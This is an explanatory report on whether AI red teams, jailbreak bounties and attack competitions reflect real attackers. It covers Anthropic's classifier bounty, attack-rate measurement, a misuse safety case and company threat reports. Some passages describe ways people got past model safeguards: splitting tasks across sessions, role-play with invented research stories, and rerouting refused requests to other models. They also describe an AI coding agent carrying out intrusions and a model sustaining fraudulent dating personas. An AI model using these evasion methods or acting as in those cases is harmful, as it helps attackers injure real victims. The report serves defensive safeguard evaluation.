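# How well AI red teams, jailbreak bounties and attack competitions represent real malicious users

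## What are AI red teams, jailbreak bounties and attack competitions?

AI red teaming means attacking an AI model with its developer's permission to find weaknesses before malicious people do. The targets are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These models contain much scientific knowledge, and their developers worry that a few users will ask for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that keep users from getting harmful help from the model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests, and a classifier is a second model that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous text. A developer can also ban an account.

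A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks depend on the details of a single question. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this is because making a weapon takes many steps. A novice (someone with little or no experience in the field) needs detailed help with nearly all of them and cannot check whether the answers are right. A universal jailbreak would reliably supply that help, as if the model had no safeguards. Uplift is the usual word for what the model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, beyond what other available means would give.

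Definitions differ on how wide a range of questions a jailbreak must work on to count as "universal". Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic require success on the vast majority of queries in a domain. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), restates that definition as a majority of the target queries. The company's August 2024 call for participants, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, referred to "a defined number of specific harmful questions". Each test has its own list of questions and pass mark, so a claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak means only that nobody reached that pass mark on that list.

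In this report, a tester is anyone who attacks a safeguard with the developer's permission, whether for a salary, a bounty or a prize. An attacker is a person or group trying to use the model to do harm.

### Three kinds of test

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security later adopted the term. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found little agreement on what it means in AI. A US presidential executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, but did not specify who besides the developers should take part, what resources they should have or whether red teaming would be enough by itself.

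Feffer and colleagues found the same vagueness in six exercises, five by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some had a single round and others had several. A few looked for a particular danger, such as risks to national security, but more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Handpicked experts had few limits on time or computing power, while crowds recruited online or at an event had limited time and tended to stay with the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Organisers usually published what they paid crowdworkers but not what expert teams cost, so less public information exists about the more skilled exercises. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater". Their sample was small and drawn from what companies had chosen to disclose, so it is limited as a guide to typical practice. It is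 still good evidence that readers can learn almost nothing about the effort behind an exercise from the term "red teaming" alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most current efforts probe technical flaws in the model and neglect the broader critical thinking that red teaming meant in its older settings.

The name given to a test of safeguards against misuse is less useful than a rough classification by who attacks, who pays, how long the test lasts and what counts as success.

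| | Contracted or government red team | Bounty | Open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Specialists whom a developer or public institute selects | Outsiders who apply and pass a screening | Anyone who signs up and accepts the rules |
| Who pays, and for what | The developer or the state, for the team's time | The developer, for each jailbreak that qualifies | A sponsor, for the first or best results |
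| How long it lasts | As long as the contract or the access runs | Weeks or months, or indefinitely | Usually days or weeks |
| What counts as success | Any weakness worth reporting, or a target set beforehand | A pass mark on a fixed list of questions | Clearing set levels or outranking other entrants |

Red teams in the narrow sense include private firms such as Haize Labs and Gray Swan, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). All three attacked prototypes of the Anthropic safeguards described below. Large developers also have their own red teams. Microsoft's had tested more than 100 products by the time of *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), and its stated aim was to emulate real attacks on whole systems, not just the model.

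Bounties came to AI from software security, where companies have long paid outsiders for reporting flaws. They were still new to chatbots in August 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Rewards have risen since. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in its 2024 round and up to $25,000 in a later round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that get the model to answer a set of biological questions. OpenAI has made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

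Both companies require participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI also runs a public safety bounty, but it excludes jailbreaks, which go to the private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026).

Open competitions admit a wider range of people. A current example is Gray Swan's Arena, which the company relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan also works as a contracted red team, so the same organisation can appear in more than one column of the table.

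### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty

The test that Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 is unusually well documented. Anthropic's prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet used two classifiers, one to check the user's input and the other to check the model's reply as it was generated. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it called a constitution.

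Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes, and received 800 applications. Another Claude model scored the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, including six it had found by other routes. Of those invited, 183 became active, which Sharma and colleagues defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

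Over two months, the testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the system was built. To grade the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse, and made a checklist of the facts its answers usually contained. A tester's answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unrestricted model did on average. For most of the programme, testers could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

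Testers filed 113 reports, of which Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 as inapplicable, off topic or superseded. No report contained answers to all ten questions at half the detail of the unrestricted model, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five answers, and no tester got more than six across all their reports. The easiest question was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in four.

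One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a deployment error that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues treated this as a flaw in the deployment, not the classifiers. That is fair if the classifiers are the object of study, but a user seeking the text would have got it either way.

Sharma and colleagues also found weaknesses in the grading. The best reports mostly earned their points by exploiting the checklist, with long or vague answers that touched many listed facts but would have been of little practical use. If so, the scores overstate what testers extracted. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own product, but the paper prints sample answers beside one from an unrestricted model, so readers can see the basis for it.

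Nobody recorded the testers' hours, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs. They divided time into slots of equal length *d* and counted a tester as working in any slot in which he or she sent at least one query. The total is *d* × *n*, where *n* is the number of such slots. To choose *d*, they surveyed testers during the programme, paid $50 for each response, and took the value that best matched the hours 69 respondents reported. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The commonly quoted figure, "over 3,000 hours", comes from the low end of that interval. The interval is wide because the method predicted poorly for respondents whose answers the researchers had held back as a check. They had to use almost the entire spread of their resampled estimates to capture the true total nine times in ten. They also warned that people may overstate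 their own hours, which would push the estimate up. The mean works out to about 26 hours for each active tester.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that this was far too much for a working product, so the bounty tested a safeguard that no company would have deployed in that form.

### The public demo of February 2025

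Anthropic had meanwhile trained an updated system that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and tested it on synthetic jailbreak attempts. On 3 February 2025 it opened a demo to the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web post announcing the demo and later its results, does not specify explicitly which classifiers the demo used. But Anthropic launched the demo alongside the updated system and focused it on chemical weapons, which that system had been trained on. The demo therefore probably used the updated system or a close relative, and if so, it had much less room to block doubtful requests than the earlier one.

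The format was also different, with eight questions arranged as levels. An automated grader judged testers' answers on the spot, in place of the bounty's single retry. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

By the close on 10 February, 339 participants had held more than 300,000 chats with the system, over an estimated 3,700 hours. Anthropic's chart shows 339 participants passing the first question, so the count apparently excludes those who tried but never passed it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. They shared $55,000, which included prizes Anthropic added for the two who had not won the advertised ones. One of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another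 had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The other two used several different jailbreaks to get through the levels, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

The classifiers, the questions, the participants and the feedback all changed between the bounty and the demo, and nobody ran the comparison that would separate their effects. The two results therefore can't be combined to show that one safeguard survived some 3,000 hours of testing and failed at 3,700. Both results are also dated. Anthropic later wrote in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first generation "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues have described a redesign that followed the discovery of further ones.

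### From testers to attackers

Sharma and colleagues used an illustrative calculation to extend their results from testers to attackers. They assumed that a weapon requires 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A step works 95% of the time if the attacker has a full answer from the model and 50% of the time if the answer has only half the detail. The best tester had extracted full answers to six questions out of ten, so they assumed that an attacker would have full answers for 60% of the steps and partial ones for the rest. A typical attempt then includes 20 steps with partial answers. Each of those cuts the chance of success by a factor of 1.9, so together they cut it by a factor of 1.9²⁰, or roughly 380,000. Sharma and colleagues reported a reduction in uplift of about five orders of magnitude.

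They called their assumptions conservative because testers had feedback that an attacker would lack, and because the calculation used the best of more than a hundred testers. But the result is extremely sensitive to how an attacker compares with that best tester. If an attacker could get full answers for 90% of the steps, only five steps would still have partial answers, and the same arithmetic would give a reduction of about 25-fold.

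In their checklist for planning a red-teaming exercise, Feffer and colleagues raise a version of this problem by asking whether the testers' resources realistically mirror the adversary's. Testers and attackers can also differ in skill, effort, patience, goals and freedom of action. Attackers may be more or less skilled than the people who apply for a bounty, both at getting past safeguards and in the science they are asking about. They may spend more or less time than the roughly 26 hours that an average active tester put in. They can also stop for half a year and come back when the model changes, whereas the bounty ended after two months and the demo after a week. Testers need an answer that satisfies a grader, while attackers need one that works. Testers also agreed to rules that no attacker would feel bound by. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demo so that testers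 could keep working on the same target, but it pointed out that in real use it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses as they appeared.

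## Where does a safety argument depend on testers matching attackers?

If a tester breaks a safeguard, the developer learns that a break is possible, whoever the tester was. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Results are harder to interpret when testers fail, or succeed only after much work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, finding no risks does not show that the risks are low. Results can change with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools.

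A developer who uses testers' results to draw conclusions about attackers has to assume something about how the two groups compare. The developer might assume that testers resemble attackers, and treat the testers' success rate as an estimate of the attackers' success rate. Or the developer might assume that testers are at least as able, equipped and motivated as attackers, and treat the testers' success rate as an upper bound, because attackers should do no better.

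If testers are much more skilled than attackers, the estimate is wrong but the bound still holds. If testers are less skilled than attackers, both are wrong and make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

### Testers as a sample

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft compare this number to the survival rate in a clinical trial, which is useful mainly because it helps doctors predict what will happen to other patients. An attack success rate is likewise useful as an estimate of some wider quantity, but red teams often don't specify what that quantity is.

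They propose that red teams define it with a "probabilistic threat model", which has three parts:

- exact criteria for what counts as a success
- a distribution over the harmful requests of interest
- the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

α is the probability that an attack achieves its goal when someone draws a request from that distribution and attacks under those conditions. A measured success rate estimates α well only if the test's requests, grading and conditions match those in the definition.

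Chouldechova and colleagues found mismatches in all three. One study reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreaking methods, but its researchers had scored the first on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and got at least one successful answer to 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single try at the same requests, though with a different automated judge. A test that stops after a few tries therefore estimates the chances only of an attacker who also stops early, and one who keeps trying can have a much better chance against the same safeguard.

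Some requests in that earlier study were also barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues thought complying with only one of the study's ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

Errors in grading distort the rate as well. Write TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR for the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In the simplest case, the expected value of the measured rate is

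TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems, with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Depending on which kind of mistake the judge makes, the measured rates could be 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Their threat model has a distribution over requests but not over attackers, whose skill and resources are held fixed. To treat testers as a sample of attackers, a developer would also need a distribution over attackers' skill, time and tools, and some reason to think the testers were typical of it. Developers do not recruit testers to be typical of attackers. Anthropic scored applicants for its Constitutional Classifiers bounty on effort, skill and ethics, and a person planning mass murder should score badly on ethics. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), people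 commonly rely on studies of misuse risk without a clear idea of where the studies' assumptions stop holding.

### A safety case that uses testers as a bound

A developer who cannot sample attackers can still try to hire testers who are more skilled than the attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how a safety argument based on such testers could work. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Its writers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. The example case builds on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommend that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming.

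The hypothetical developer in the example has a model that could give meaningful help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, so the developer cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Instead, it wants to show that, with safeguards, the model does not raise expected harm (deaths per year, for instance) above a threshold. The main premises follow, using Clymer and colleagues' numbering.

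| Premise | Evidence the developer would offer |
|---|---|
| C1. The model can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one specified route to harm | Experts' assessment of tests of the model's abilities |
| C2.1. The developer will correct the deployment within a month of identifying excessive risk | Written policies |
| C2.2.1.2. The test requests represent those that attackers would make | Expert assessment |
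| C2.2.1.3. The safeguards in the test are a conservative proxy for those in use | The only difference is how often the developer repairs weaknesses |
| C2.2.1.4. Individual testers are more competent on average than individual novices, with competitive resources and good incentives | The testers' hiring, pay, independence and access |
| C2.2.1.5. The model behaves in the test as it will in use | Arguments that deception by the model and tampering with its training are implausible here |
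| C2.2.2. The estimate of the time that account bans cost attackers is conservative | A separate team of testers, with an expert adjustment for illegal methods |
| C2.2.3. The calculation of current risk is conservative | Expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs |
| C2.2.4. The calculation also bounds the risk over the following month or more if safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations, with expert assessment of their assumptions |
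| C2.3. The bound on risk for the coming month is below the threshold | The result of the calculation |
| C3. The safeguards will stay in place or improve | Written policies, and the lack of any outsider likely to be able and motivated to remove them |

Only C2.2.1.4 directly compares testers with attackers, but other premises also depend on the comparison. C2.2.2 requires a second group of testers who are good at getting round bans. Under C2.1, the developer promises to act within a month of identifying a risk, and it relies on continued testing after release to identify risks. If attackers find a jailbreak well before testers do, that month begins well after attackers can start using it.

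C1 determines whom the testers have to outperform. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. C1 is the only reason for leaving out trained scientists and well-funded groups. If the experts are wrong and the model gives such people dangerous help, the developer can fully satisfy C2.2.1.4 and still have no bound on what these people could do.

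### How testers' time becomes an estimate of risk

Suppose testers need 200 hours to get past a safeguard. A developer can't tell whether that is enough without knowing how much time attackers have and how much time the model would save them. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the uplift model in the safety case as the link between red-teaming results and estimates of real risk.

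The testers supply the evasion cost, E(r), which is the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have *r* harmful requests answered. Each tester works on a set of requests, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model). The results give a curve for each tester relating time spent to requests answered. The developer adds time for the bans each tester would have received, then combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

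Experts estimate most of the other inputs, including the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), and the distribution of the time *T* that attackers will invest, with density f_T(t). They also estimate p_none(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time *t* if no AI model is available. Tests of the model's abilities help them estimate p_pre(t), the same probability if a model without safeguards is available, and *Q*, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day.

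The risk without the model, the risk with the safeguarded model and the uplift are then:

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

(At least one copy of the paper has p_pre in the formula for R_none. The definitions require p_none, since otherwise a safeguarded model could only ever appear to reduce risk.)

The remaining unknown is p_post(t), the probability of success with the safeguarded model. Clymer and colleagues obtain it from this equation:

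p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day takes *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same attacker gets the same answers and has the same chance of success, but *E*(*r*) days later. Safeguards therefore reduce risk in this model only because some attackers run out of time or patience during the delay. The calculation accounts for any difference between testers and attackers in getting past safeguards, including skill, tools and access to other people's jailbreaks, only if *E*(*r*) reflects it.

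Clymer and colleagues list six simplifying assumptions behind the uplift model. For example, they assume that attempts are independent, that time is the only thing the AI model changes, and that safeguards do not alter which requests attackers make or in what order. They accept that some of these assumptions are false but believe that a developer can make all of them conservative. They also call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. One of those inputs, p_none, depends on what motivated people could do with conventional tools such as web search. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely measure this.

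### What happens when the evasion cost is wrong

An invented example shows how much depends on E(r). Suppose the time attackers are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, so many give up early and a few continue for a long time. The share who would work for at least *t* days is then e^(−t/60). With an unrestricted model, an attacker making one request a day succeeds after exactly 30 days. Without any AI model, the same project takes 120 days.

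Testers find that the safeguards add 60 days to the 30 days of work. If attackers are as fast as testers, they need 90 days, and e^(−90/60), or 22%, of attempts succeed. But if attackers get past the safeguards three times as fast as testers, the safeguards add only 20 days. If attackers obtain a ready-made jailbreak, the safeguards add almost no time.

| | Days needed | Attempts that succeed | Uplift, in percentage points |
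|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 14% | none |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 61% | 47 |
| Safeguards, attackers as fast as testers | 90 | 22% | 9 |
| Safeguards, attackers three times as fast as testers | 50 | 43% | 30 |
| Safeguards, attackers with a ready-made jailbreak | about 30 | about 61% | about 47 |

The developer would calculate that the safeguards had removed about four fifths of the uplift. If attackers were three times as fast as testers, the safeguards would have removed little more than a third. Overestimating attackers' speed is less serious. If attackers were half as fast as testers, they would need 150 days with the model and would do better without it, so the true uplift would be zero and the developer's figure would be nine points too high. That error could still harm the developer, and Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative tests risk "crying wolf".

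The damage from a given error also depends on how attackers' available time varies. Suppose every attacker had exactly 80 days. If they worked at the testers' speed, they would all run out of time and the safeguards would seem to work perfectly, but if they worked three times as fast, they would all succeed. The developer can rely only on experts' judgement to decide which distribution of time is closer to the truth.

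Ready-made jailbreaks cause a different kind of failure, because the attackers who use them don't need to be better than the testers at anything. The testers' 60 days could accurately measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but someone who copies one from a website doesn't need to spend that time. Clymer and colleagues expect that many people who are not attackers will look for jailbreaks after a release, and that some will share what they find. Their hypothetical developer therefore lets testers search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might, and keeps testing for as long as the model is in use. The developer also buys jailbreaks itself if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

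Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly became available after release. With their example inputs, risk took three months to reach the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out the rest of their plans. On that basis, improving the safeguards or restricting access within a month seemed fast enough. But the month begins only when the developer identifies the problem, so testers have at most two months to find a jailbreak that attackers already possess. The margin would be shorter for a harm that takes days to bring about. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to make for such harms, or for any that need only a few requests.

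### What "more competent on average" leaves out

The developer would offer five pieces of evidence for C2.2.1.4:

- It hires contractors for their technical record in getting past safeguards.
- It pays testers large sums for doing so in ways that match the threat.
- Testers have no competing interest in the outcome, such as shares in the company.
- They have at least the resources and information that a novice would have.
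- The developer does not train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, except through the routine repairs that would also happen in use. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping these particular testers and no one else.

This is sensible evidence that the testers are good, but only the contractors have these credentials. Clymer and colleagues assume that the red team also includes people from a public bounty. Bounty entrants make the team more varied, so it may find jailbreaks that the contractors would miss, but they could also lower its average skill.

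A larger problem is that C2.2.1.4 requires only that testers be better on average. In their appendix on choosing a red team, Clymer and colleagues recommend a much stronger standard, which is to hire contractors skilled enough to be an upper bound on novices' ability to jailbreak.

In the invented example above, suppose that a third of attackers need five days to get past the safeguards and the rest need 1,000. The attackers' average is then about 670 days, compared with 60 for the testers, so by that measure the testers are far more competent. The slow attackers gain nothing from the AI model. The fast ones succeed in 56% of attempts, compared with 14% without the model. Averaged across all attackers, the uplift is 14 percentage points, more than the nine the developer calculated from the testers' results. If the slow attackers were even slower, the average time would rise but the uplift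 would stay the same.

The bound is reliable only if, for any number of days, the share of attackers who could get past the safeguards in that time is no larger than the share of testers who could. The uplift model allows for variation between people, since E(r) is a random variable, but the developer measures that variation among testers and assumes it covers attackers. The formulas also treat how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards as unrelated to how long he or she will keep trying. If the best jailbreakers are also the most persistent attackers, the calculation could understate the risk.

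A more cautious developer could use the fastest tester's curve instead of combining them all. Sharma and colleagues similarly based their 50-step calculation on the best tester from Anthropic's bounty. This keeps weaker testers from lowering the estimate, but the best of a hundred or so testers may still be slower than the best of the much larger number of people who try after release. One fast person who publishes a jailbreak can also reduce the effort everyone else needs to evade the safeguards, including attackers who could never have found the jailbreak themselves.

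Premise C2.2.1.4 compares the testers with novices, but all five pieces of evidence for it describe only the testers. To check the premise, a developer would also need to know how skilled real attackers are, how long they keep trying and how often they use jailbreaks that other people have found.

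## What is known about people who misuse AI systems?

Most direct evidence about attackers comes from companies that run AI models and investigate the accounts they ban. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some of what they find. Their reports describe particular attackers in detail but contain few figures that a developer could use to calculate risk.

### What the companies can see

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in early 2024. The June edition of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases of social engineering, covert influence and hacking. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight case studies, seven of them about scams or covert influence campaigns.

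The largest dataset comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, and the study included only those with enough detail to classify under MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

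Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involving a wider range of harms, including fraud, surveillance, weapons and biology. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. One investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and another with a tip from an outside group that tracks Russian influence campaigns.

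Google owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins at other organisations, so it can sometimes detect attackers who used another company's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's cases with misuse of Google's Gemini model and other research, but doesn't give a total number of cases. In one case, Google concluded that criminals had used AI, probably not Gemini, to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The evidence for AI use was in the code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score.

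### Skill

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. To see whether technical skill predicted risk, they removed skill from the score and compared skill with the remaining score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score.

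The tasks the attackers used Claude for were more informative. Only 54 of the 832 attackers used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had broken into, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

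The correlation covers only attackers Anthropic caught, and Anthropic assigned the scores itself. If skilled attackers usually escape notice, the skilled attackers in the data may be the careless ones, which would make skill look less important than it is.

However, individual cases show unskilled people doing serious damage. Anthropic (2025) described criminals with few technical skills who used AI to develop ransomware. Its 2026 report described an espionage operation that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A single French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations and got into at least 14. Google's chief threat analyst said that most attackers still go after known weaknesses, but faster and at greater scale (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors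 using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

In these reports, "skill" means skill at hacking. A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe depends instead on how good attackers are at getting past a model's safeguards. A mediocre hacker may be much better at this than an excellent hacker who has never tried it.

### GTG-1002

The highest-scoring attacker in Guru and colleagues' data was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign that the company disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic suspects that a state sponsored the group, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

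Its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run software, to open-source programs for testing network security. Claude could then run those programs itself instead of suggesting commands for a person to type. It surveyed targets, broke into networks, moved through them and copied data, deciding what to do next and what to collect.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, in 13 of the catalogue's 14 categories, but Guru and colleagues found several low-risk attackers who had used more. The researchers attribute GTG-1002's higher score to the software it built around the model, which joined separate steps into one continuous operation.

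The security programs used in this campaign were free, so people without a state sponsor's money and staff can copy much of the method. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method among every class of hacker it investigated, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it. A bounty that asks testers for written answers to a list of questions gives little information about attackers who use this method, because their success depends on getting a model to carry out a long series of actions.

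### Ways past the safeguards

The companies describe attackers' methods of getting past safeguards case by case and do not report how often each is used overall. Guru and colleagues found "defense evasion" in 84.4% of accounts, but the term refers to hiding from a victim's security systems, not to getting past Claude's safeguards.

**Splitting up a task.** Anthropic describes four groups that used Claude to develop weapons software, and all four spread the work over many sessions to conceal what they were building. An Iranian attacker making surveillance software broke projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of this attacker's openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the attacker split up the work.

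Some malicious users disguise their purpose. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers who told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a story about research to explain the request, a technique it called simple. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian operative in the Central African Republic had Claude score journalists partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operative gave the weighting a neutral name and carried on.

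Some attackers don't need a jailbreak because their requests look ordinary. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. A test of how hard jailbreaks are to find would not have measured the risk of this kind of misuse.

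The clearest case of switching models to get around refusals is a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. Its developer knew that Claude's safeguards annoyed these customers and built a system that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. A later version sent biology requests straight to more permissive models, and the developer wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude.

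The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also reports that attackers increasingly use several models. Different models are good at different jobs, so this alone does not show that refusals drove attackers to other models. The dating-app company, for example, used one model for conversation, another for short suggested replies and a third for pictures.

The most systematic search for jailbreaks in Anthropic's report was by an AI company that wanted to train its own model on Claude's private reasoning. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a much larger operation. It was attacking protections against copying the model, so the case is only indirect evidence about safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful help. It does show that a well-funded attacker can run an automated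 search much like a red team's.

The evidence is weakest on whether malicious users borrow jailbreaks. Google found attackers using public software to register accounts automatically and to pool access to several models, and Anthropic found them using public hacking frameworks. These examples show only that attackers borrow other tools, but people who readily do that would probably borrow jailbreaks too, which would save them the time that testers spent finding them.

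Most of the methods in these cases are simple, perhaps because attackers are worse at jailbreaking than professional testers, or because they had no reason to try anything harder. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, so its cases come almost entirely from models with weaker safeguards. One researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Testers who have to attack a particular model can't switch to a weaker one.

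### Persistence and access

Many of these operations probably took more working time than the average tester put into Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers bounty. The bird flu researcher worked with Claude for several weeks. The French-speaking activist ran a campaign for a month, and a Chinese military researcher produced 12 versions of a set of targeting software. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check ways of exploiting them.

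These figures cover whole projects, including long periods when the model helped without objection, so they aren't estimates of how long evasion takes. An attacker might work on a project for a month and spend an hour of it on evasion. The figures do show that some attackers have enough time to accept a delay of several days.

Bans do little to stop some attackers. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days. Another operation had two large pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the operation quickly moved its traffic to the second. OpenAI also reported the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia.

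Stolen access keys make bans even less effective. A key is a code that lets software use a model through a customer's account, and the customer is charged for that use. The activist used stolen keys for the whole campaign, with software that switched between them. Members of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the model's provider, this traffic appears to come from the legitimate customer.

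When a key is banned, an attacker with hundreds of stolen keys loses only the time it takes to switch to another. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the experts' adjustment for illegal methods could therefore matter more than the testers' estimate of how much bans hinder attackers.

Persistent attackers did not always succeed. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. An attacker can also be a bounty hunter. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted.

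### Attackers who want mass casualties

Most attackers in these reports want money, secrets or political influence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Google found that they most often used AI for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

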